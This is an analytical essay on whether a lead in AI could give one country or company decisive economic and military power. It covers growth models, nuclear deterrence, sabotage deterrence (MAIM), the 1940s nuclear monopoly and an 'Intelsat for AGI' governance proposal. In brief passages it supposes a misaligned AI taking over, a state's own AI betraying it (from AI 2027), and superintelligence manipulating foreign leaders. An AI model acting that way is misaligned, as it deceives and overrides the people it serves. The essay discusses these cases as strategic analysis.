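Davidson thinks it is unlikely but plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, then buy up most of the world's compute, lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its competitors.

The company would then need more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, far too much for a company to buy, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of them and they doubled every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion ($1 trillion × 2⁹).

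Monthly doubling is a very strong assumption. Davidson himself estimates that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months, and would take more than eight years to pass $400 trillion. He later added that he should have started the timeline after an intelligence explosion in software, when the company's AI would be much more capable. He now thinks the company's chances are better than he first suggested.

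It is easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that would spread its technology, because a company has one management. Davidson therefore expects diffusion to be less of a problem for a company. But the company's home government would see it acquiring enough industry to build an army, and would have strong reasons to step in long before the ninth month.

### The RAND model

Sytsma's model does not explain how a country would stop its technology from spreading. It represents diffusion with a few numbers and asks when a lead grows in spite of it. There are two blocs, a leader and a follower, and three main gaps between them:

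- The technology gap, x, measures how much better the leader's AI and production methods are.
- The deployment gap, z, measures how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy.
- The hardware gap, h, measures how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and power.

All three are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much as the follower. The income gap, y, follows from them. If investment adjusts quickly and both blocs pay the same for capital, y = x + z.

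The leader begins with a temporary advantage. Once that fades, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

- Change in x = λx·x + β·z
- Change in z = ρ·x + λz·z
- Change in h = μ·y + λh·h

The three λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. If λx is −0.14, copying halves the technology gap in about five years. If λx is positive, the technology gap widens by itself, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. The other terms link the gaps. Using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve it (β), better AI gets more use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

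A lead can widen even when λx is negative. Suppose for a moment that the technology gap stays fixed at x. Better technology raises deployment until the deployment gap settles at ρx/|λz|. Learning from that extra deployment then adds βρx/|λz| to the technology gap each year, while copying removes |λx|x. The gap widens if learning adds more than copying removes, which gives the condition

βρ > λxλz

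Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel.

Hardware is scarce in the model when the leader wants a larger lead in deployment than its lead in hardware allows. It can then use only as much AI as it has the hardware to run, and the income gap becomes x + h. A wider lead now has to come from income that the leader invests in hardware. The same reasoning gives a different condition:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

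The difference matters in a case that Sytsma calls the "stable gap", which is stable only because the leader can't get enough hardware. All three λs are −0.15, so each gap would halve in under five years if nothing else affected it. The links are β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.05. With plentiful hardware, βρ = 0.08 is more than λxλz = 0.0225, so the lead widens. With scarce hardware, βμ = 0.01 is less than λx(λh + μ) = (−0.15) × (−0.10) = 0.015, so the lead shrinks.

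The "stable gap" figures also show what export controls could do. Suppose the leader restricts chip sales, and this slows the follower's progress in both technology and hardware, so that λx and λh change from −0.15 to −0.12. The right-hand side of the second condition falls to 0.12 × 0.07 = 0.0084. That is less than 0.01, so the lead now widens even with scarce hardware. But it would widen by less than 1% a year, so the change may take generations to matter.

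### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's initial advantage lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. Each run covered 20 years.

The two blocs were on course to converge in about 20–24% of runs, depending on those settings. In 39–62% of runs, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower by year 20, which requires growing about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining runs the lead was widening slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A run could therefore count as a decisive economic advantage even if the leader was not yet very dominant.

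A longer head start hardly changed how many runs converged, but it made extreme gaps more common. When investment was fast, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. Slow investment mostly delayed the widening of the gap.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs (96%) that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 82, investment in hardware drove 80 and the development flywheel drove only two. A leader whose AI use is spreading quickly usually runs short of hardware, and its growth then depends on how much income it can invest in chips and power. The runs with an intelligence explosion also reached a hundredfold gap faster, in about ten years on average.

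These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not probabilities that a country will dominate. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and a draw includes an intelligence explosion when λx is positive, which happens 62.5% of the time. If the range had ended at 0.10, only 25% of draws would have included one.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up lasts as a gap after copying. He chose the last two figures for simplicity. The calculation also adds a fixed amount to the gap each year, whereas a positive λx makes the gap grow faster as it widens.

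The ranges for the other links also favour divergence. Sytsma drew β and ρ evenly between 0 and 1 because no evidence supports narrower ranges. Even if λx and λz both took the values most favourable to the follower, about 65% of those draws would satisfy the flywheel condition while hardware was plentiful.

The simulation results depend heavily on whether there is an intelligence explosion, which is disputed. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had one (a positive λx), and 1,942 of those, or roughly 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion, 82 did, or about 5%. Someone who gave an explosion a 10% chance would get an overall figure of about 13%, well below the 39–62% in the full set, though that estimate would still depend on the ranges used for the other inputs.

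The model also leaves out trade in goods, which is central to Davidson's essay, and it puts no upper limit on how far apart the blocs can grow. If followers copied faster when they were further behind, some of the gaps that grow forever in the model would instead become very large but stay finite.

### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced compute and the supplies it needs to expand. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards and government purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table gives the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented by year 20.

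| Follower's response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial nearly always worked when the leader depended on reinvesting its income, because it interrupted that investment. It rarely worked against an intelligence explosion. When it failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by little more than a year on average. Early strong denial did somewhat better, preventing about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in explosion runs.

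The contrast is partly built into the test. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while λx can be as high as 0.50 in explosion runs, so denial can reverse the sign of λx only when the explosion is already very weak. The simulations don't show whether a real government could do more, for example by cutting off most of the leader's supply of new chips. The figures for runs without an explosion come from only about 80 cases.

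Both responses depend on the follower controlling something the leader needs. A bloc that made essential chip-making machines could withhold them, but a poorer country with no such product would have little to withhold.

### How far behind are the followers now?

Current AI models provide some direct evidence of how quickly AI capabilities spread between countries. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of that index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That fits Dario Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months.

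Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are also months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI at first put the average lag at three months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that since January the average lag had been about four months, slightly longer than in October 2025. The lag was longer in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on that measure, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

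These lags depend on how one measures them. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in 2026. It also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take nearly seven months instead of four. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) argues that a single number also doesn't show which abilities open models lack. He expects them to keep following closed models without catching up.

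Individual releases can make the followers look much closer. In July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model, Kimi K3. A day after its release, scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it ranked third, behind two American models, on an independent index by the company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3 beat one of those two models, Claude Fable 5, on 12 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results. Companies choose which of their own results to publish, so the independent ranking is better evidence.

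So far, diffusion has kept followers within about a year of the leader but has not brought them level. The lag has held steady, whereas in Sytsma's model copying eventually closes it. This suggests that American companies are making new advances about as quickly as others copy the old ones.

The evidence also covers only one of Sytsma's three gaps. Test scores measure how good a country's AI is, but not how widely its businesses use AI or how many chips the country has. Export controls mainly restrict chips, so they could have a large effect that wouldn't show up in test scores.

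A seven-month lag matters more when growth is faster. If output grows by 3% a year, a country seven months ahead of another on the same path is less than 2% richer. If output doubles every year, the leader is about 50% richer, and if it doubles every month, as in Davidson's company example, the leader is 128 times as rich. The lag could also shrink if followers used AI to copy faster. If copying sped up twelvefold, seven months would become about two and a half weeks, too short for output to double even at the monthly rate.

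## Could an AI lead become military dominance, and could rivals prevent it?

A country that seemed likely to produce most of the world's output would frighten its rivals, some of which have nuclear weapons. To rule over them, the leading country would have to disarm them, outmanoeuvre them or make their weapons useless. The rivals might try to wreck its AI project first.

### From AGI project to world government

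The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar made Forethought's argument that the first AGI project could end up ruling the world. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), the forum version of their note, also lists other possible outcomes. Bottlenecks could slow progress until competitors catch up, a misaligned AI could take over, society could slowly deteriorate, or governments could coordinate well.

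Their argument has five steps, and they support some much better than others.

| Step | Support in the note |
|---|---|
| The project can align its AGI | Assumed |
| Its governing board has the last word on what the AGI obeys | Argued briefly: the project must choose someone, and the board is the obvious choice |
| AGI quickly leads to superintelligence | A condition of the scenario; they call an intelligence explosion "fairly likely" but don't argue for it |
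| Superintelligence lets the project dominate everyone else | A list of possible feats, which they call speculative |
| Nobody stops the project in time | Left open |

On the third step, MacAskill and Hadshar say we can't rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated in one project. That is a good reason to prepare for such an explosion, but it doesn't make one likely.

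The fourth step includes disarming every other military power without bloodshed. Many nuclear specialists doubt that even a very advanced AI could do this. The project might not need to disarm them if it could manipulate other governments into going along with it.

The fifth and last step is partly self-defeating, because the more convincing the first four look to Beijing or Moscow, the harder those governments will try to make it fail. Forethought warns that the prospect of a world government makes excluded countries more likely to steal model weights, cut corners on safety or attack the project.

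### What nuclear weapons still protect

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening a nuclear response. It depends on a secure second strike, meaning that enough weapons would survive any attack to devastate the attacker. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained why they expect deterrence to keep limiting what an AI leader can do.

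In disputes between nuclear powers, Winter-Levy said, the side willing to take the greater risk usually wins, rather than the side with the larger economy. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little power over Russia on matters that Russian leaders consider vital. The United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, ten times the gap that Sytsma's simulations treated as extreme, and still can't make it give up what it cares about most.

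In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) conclude that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if deterrence survives. But deterrence works only against threats serious enough to make nuclear retaliation believable. An American president could credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion of the United States, but probably not over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country with much better AI could therefore win one proxy war after another, even while nuclear weapons protected its rivals from invasion.

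In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a similar distinction between "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, and a "strategic monopoly", which would leave its rivals entirely at its mercy. Subnuclear dominance would resemble a stronger form of American hegemony. Imposing a world government on China or Russia would require something close to a strategic monopoly.

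### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut the links between the rival's leaders and forces, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable the arsenals of all other states without suffering unacceptable damage. Disarming only China would not meet that definition, because Russia would still have its missiles.

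Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find them, but their owners could jam sensors, deploy decoys and keep the submarines close to home. Winter-Levy cited the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

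Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, since the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. But the countermeasures are cheap. A government can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster, and none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's.

Disarming a nuclear rival is difficult because the attacker has to find every weapon. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it destroys all 110 only 33% of the time (0.99¹¹⁰). Even at 99.9% each, at least one would survive about 10% of the time. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. The chances would not be independent, though, because a decoy that fooled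 the AI once would probably fool it repeatedly. This makes complete success more likely than the calculation suggests, but it also means that a failure could leave many weapons intact.

Missile defence would have to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. Their flight from Russia or China takes less than 30 minutes, and the warheads can travel among decoys that imitate them. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

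Winter-Levy thought cyberattacks on command networks were the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker, and the hardest to assess. Governments protect these networks heavily, and some bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders died. An attacker also can't test its malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war.

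How much of a rival's nuclear arsenal a strike would need to destroy is a political question. Many academics think that destroying 90% achieves little, since the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that took this view might threaten a strike even with imperfect technology, particularly if its AI reduced the expected damage much further.

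AI would also make deception easier. Hendrycks and colleagues list weapons that could undermine deterrence, including a "fog of war machine" that hides a state's real intentions and forces behind elaborate fakes. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes work by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who instead expects AI deception to help deterrence hold. Geist has the stronger case on disarming strikes. An attacker must be nearly certain that such a strike will work, so the defender only has to create doubt.

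### The argument from falling costs

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks cost has been the main obstacle to a disarming strike. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he expects AI-assisted research to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leader in AI could then afford dense networks of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

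His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defender.

A tenfold fall in costs is a lot to expect from automating office work. Pimpale supports the figure with the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% pays for making and launching the products. Even if AI eliminated all spending on research and administration, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require the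 cost of making and launching to fall by roughly 70–80%.

Pimpale gives some reasons to think the cost could fall a long way. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand dollars. Much of the difference pays for research and testing. Defence suppliers also spend heavily on paperwork and security-cleared staff. A large saving therefore seems possible, but costs would have to fall at every supplier.

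Decoys could cancel much of the saving. If each missile released ten decoys that interceptors couldn't distinguish from the warhead, the defence would need 11 interceptors at $100,000 each, spending $1.1 million to stop a $1 million missile. Interceptors in orbit could strike before the decoys separated, but most of them would be too far from the launch site when the missile was fired.

Pimpale also thinks AI could weaken the moral restraint on nuclear war. More accurate missiles can destroy a silo with a much smaller explosion, and he estimates that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. Leaders might find such a strike easier to accept. But they would still have to believe the estimate, and a single surviving submarine could kill millions of people in their own country in retaliation.

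### Which side would move faster?

Both sides of this debate agree that speed matters, because a leader gains a window for attack if its AI improves faster than its rivals can protect their weapons. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines at times from the 1960s to the 1980s, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. Even so, it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

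Rivals would get some warning as the leader built its hardware. The first American satellite of the radar type Pimpale has in mind is due to launch in 2028, and missile defences take years to build. If the leader's fleet of satellites and interceptors doubled every year, as Davidson expects physical capital to do just after AGI, a tenfold increase would take more than three years. Rivals would see the launches and could build more missiles and decoys, although Pimpale thinks a country with weaker AI would spend more on each addition than the leader would spend to counter it.

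Better software could be much harder to notice. An AI might learn to find launchers in satellite images the United States already has, and nothing visible would change. Even so, the president would have to trust an untested system before ordering a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy expects military testing, planning and political approval to lag behind the technology even if AI improves within weeks.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. It also suggests that the leader could take away a rival's power in steps too small to provoke nuclear war, or use AI to persuade the rival's leaders not to respond. Nuclear weapons protect a government only if it recognises when to threaten their use. In *AI 2027*, the US AI Safer-4 wins in a similar way, because China's own AI betrays it and the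 US doesn't need to find China's nuclear submarines.

AI could also make nuclear war more likely without making victory possible. Experts at a series of RAND workshops concluded that what rivals believe AI can do matters at least as much as what it can actually do. Goldstein and Salib warn that a government that feared losing its arsenal might let junior officers launch weapons or install an automatic launch system. Either would make an accidental war more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the risks could instead make leaders more careful about where they use AI, and describes the existing evidence as nascent at best.

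### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state that saw a rival racing towards superintelligence would sabotage the project rather than wait to find out whether its own nuclear weapons still worked. They think the fear of sabotage could keep everyone from racing. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked.

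A rival would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly corrupt a training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that it could use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the project could not hide from all of this. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as usual and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get inside.

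To keep the threat from turning into a war, they recommend that governments tell one another in advance what would provoke each kind of attack, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. They also recommend that governments agree not to fortify their AI projects. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

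But the analogy with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness, because MAD threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while MAIM tries to stop a project before it succeeds. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list several features that make nuclear retaliation believable but are missing from AI sabotage. AI improves gradually, so there may be no unmistakable event like a nuclear attack to respond to. Governments can see missiles coming, but a foreign AI project may be hard to observe. A nuclear counterattack would almost certainly do terrible damage, whereas a company whose data centre was sabotaged might rebuild it or train its model elsewhere.

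#### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a large fleet of AI systems doing fully autonomous AI research is a usable red line. They add that a vague threat can still work. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without defining "enough", and no country has yet taken down the American power grid.

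Events in 2026 show how hard it might be to apply their line. Claude took over much more of Anthropic's research during the year, but people still supervised it, and a Chinese official who wanted to act before full autonomy would have had no obvious time to do so. Even METR, working with the company's own data, could only roughly estimate the speed-up. A spy agency might see things that METR did not, but it would still have to judge what they meant for the balance of power.

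*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, an American non-profit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, points out that such schemes also depend on timing. Rivals must be able to detect and interrupt a stage of AI progress early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. The critic David Abecassis thinks the final stage might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a government that relied on sabotage would have to strike before the dangerous stage began, and might attack a project that was never going to succeed.

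#### Would the threat deter anyone?

Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that a state threatened with sabotage loses its project whether or not it gives in, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

A made-up example shows when this objection holds. Suppose winning is worth 20 to a government, the project costs 1, and sabotage succeeds 90% of the time. The expected value of racing is 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1, compared with zero for stopping. If racing also brings a 5% chance of a war in which the government would lose 100, the value falls to −4 and the government should stop. In this example, sabotage deters only because it could lead to war. But the saboteur would also suffer in that war, so it might decide not to sabotage the project. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack.

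Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of attack helps even if a rival keeps racing. The rival would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. They also say that the critics' objections are to the race itself, since poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. The criticism of the race is fair, but a policy of preparing attacks still needs to make early strikes less likely than they would be without it. Their case that MAIM would do this depends on inspections and clear communication, which rivals would have to accept before a crisis.

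*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack, rivals could threaten them only with a missile strike, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Companies have good reasons to protect their models from thieves and terrorists, but the same protection could take away a rival government's mildest ways to intervene. The AI Futures Project's Plan A deals with this by putting data centres where the other side can destroy them.

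In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if only America develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25%.

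The other 75% includes futures in which China keeps up and has no reason to attack, or the two countries go to war, so it is not the chance of American domination. Delaney treats his three judgements as largely independent, but he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a violent American response. Governments have sabotaged weaker countries' weapons programmes before, as with Stuxnet, but openly attacking the most valuable industry of another nuclear power would be a much greater step.

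### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. That period is the closest historical test of whether a country with a seemingly decisive military lead will use it to govern the world.

At first, American officials tried to put nuclear technology under international control. In early 1946, a panel led by David Lilienthal wrote a plan and submitted it to a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential scientist. The Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected a system that relied only on inspectors, because civilian nuclear power and bomb-making use much of the same material and equipment. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium supplies and run the dangerous plants. Any country that operated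 such a plant on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a large advantage by seizing those on its territory.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added guaranteed punishment for violators, which he insisted no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come before controls, and it refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American position by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

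Each government asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's terms would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb programme while America still had bombs. America would have had to disarm under the Soviet terms before it could check what the Soviets were doing. Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin had already ordered a rapid effort to build a bomb.

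The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to press harder. He thought that only a world authority with a monopoly of serious weapons could prevent an eventual nuclear war, and that the West should create it before the Soviet Union had the bomb. He proposed that America and its allies form the authority, invite Moscow to join and, if it refused, apply pressure up to the threat of war. He expected the Soviet government to give way. Hendrycks and colleagues describe him as proposing preventive nuclear strikes, but his published argument was mostly for an ultimatum, though the difference would have mattered little if Moscow had refused and the West had carried out the threat.

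American leaders never issued that ultimatum. Winter-Levy gives several reasons: they doubted that the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack, they had just finished a world war, and they didn't want to be the aggressor in another. The United States also lacked the means to win easily. Its stockpile contained nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 the Harmon Report, a military study, examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Red Army from advancing into western Europe.

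The nuclear monopoly did not let the United States get its way even in smaller disputes. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin, and the United States flew in food and coal. American officials also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. Weeks before the Soviet test in August 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

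### How far the comparison goes

Washington offered to share control of nuclear technology on terms that preserved its lead during the transition, and Moscow saw those terms as a trap. An American government that asked China to stop training advanced models, and promised to share the benefits later, would face the same suspicion. Espionage by the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others shortened the American lead by giving Moscow details of the bomb. A thief who copied an AI model's weights could take the finished product as well as the design.

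Unlike the Soviet Union that Truman faced in 1946, China and Russia can strike American cities with nuclear weapons. American leaders were unwilling to force a world authority on a rival without the bomb, and they have more reason to hesitate against rivals that have it. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but again held back.

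Other differences could make an AI lead more useful than the atomic monopoly was. An atomic bomb could destroy a city but could not police it, run its economy or disarm its army without killing people. A superintelligence might do all three, so a government could seek control without ordering a massacre, and the objections that restrained Truman would carry less weight. AI that improves AI could also widen the lead while rivals were still deciding how to respond, whereas having atomic bombs did not speed up the making of more bombs. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the atomic bomb to the world, but a project could keep an AI breakthrough secret for some time.

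The decision might also rest with different people. Truman had to think about Congress, allies and voters, and thousands of people would have had to prepare and carry out an attack. MacAskill and Hadshar's project might need only the agreement of its board and the obedience of its AI. The American record from 1945 to 1949 is evidence of how an elected government behaved when force was slow and took many resources, so it is much weaker evidence of how a small board would behave if it could get its way within weeks and with few resources.

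## What form could a US-led world authority take?

If the board of an AI project could end up deciding for the whole world, its membership and voting rules matter a great deal. William MacAskill proposes a detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States and eight allies would build AGI together, while other countries would agree not to build their own. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that set up the first worldwide network of communications satellites. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, and includes a draft treaty to give people something specific to criticise.

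### Intelsat for AGI

Nine countries would found the organisation. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share secret intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential to that supply, but it would not be a founder because its absence might make China more willing to join. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, MacAskill suggests that Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for its chip factories. China could invest too, but he presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

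Members would pay for the project and own it in these proportions:

| Owner | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half split equally and half by population | Unclear |
| Later investors | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

A country would be in good standing if it had not attacked a member or trained a very large AI model without permission. The draft sets the limit at 10²⁷ training calculations, but the organisation could change it. Countries in good standing could buy access to the project's AI and trade in AI products, and the project would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. All other countries would lose AI-related trade.

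Members would also need permission to train models above the limit. The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. Its training runs might be three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly, at least for a while, so that it could pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion without a rival overtaking it.

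A simple majority of votes would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include the limits on what the AI may be trained to obey, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and any change to the treaty.

Two physical safeguards would back up the voting rules. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for them. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founding countries, so that nobody could unlock them unless six agreed.

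MacAskill suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing for this. The encryption key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and the type of curve is chosen so that six points are enough to determine it. Each founder gets one point. Any six founders can reconstruct the curve and find the key, but five founders together learn nothing about the key.

The arrangement would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

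### The original Intelsat

In the early 1960s, the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the US chose to share that lead. The American government wanted a propaganda victory in developing countries and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but realised they lacked the technology.

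The United States kept the United Nations out of the negotiations because it expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. In August 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created two years earlier, managed the satellite system.

Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the network, which gave the United States 60.1%. That share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed support from allies with 12.5% of the votes. On some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, most decisions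 were unanimous.

In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. Talks began in 1969, the year the network reached every continent, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, no matter how much the country used the network, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

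The United States once gave up majority control of an important technology, less than nine years after the interim agreement. But that technology was a telephone and television network, and the US armed forces kept their own satellites. Governments can't separate civilian and military uses of AGI as easily, because a system that can run a factory could probably also plan a war.

The promise to renegotiate may also be worth much less this time. In 1964 the Europeans expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so they could accept poor terms and wait for a stronger bargaining position. If AGI makes the American lead grow, the allies will have less bargaining power when renegotiation begins than when they signed. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence. The draft treaty sets a deadline for permanent terms but no consequence for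 missing it. An ally that wanted lasting influence would do better to get it in the first agreement.

### Who could outvote whom?

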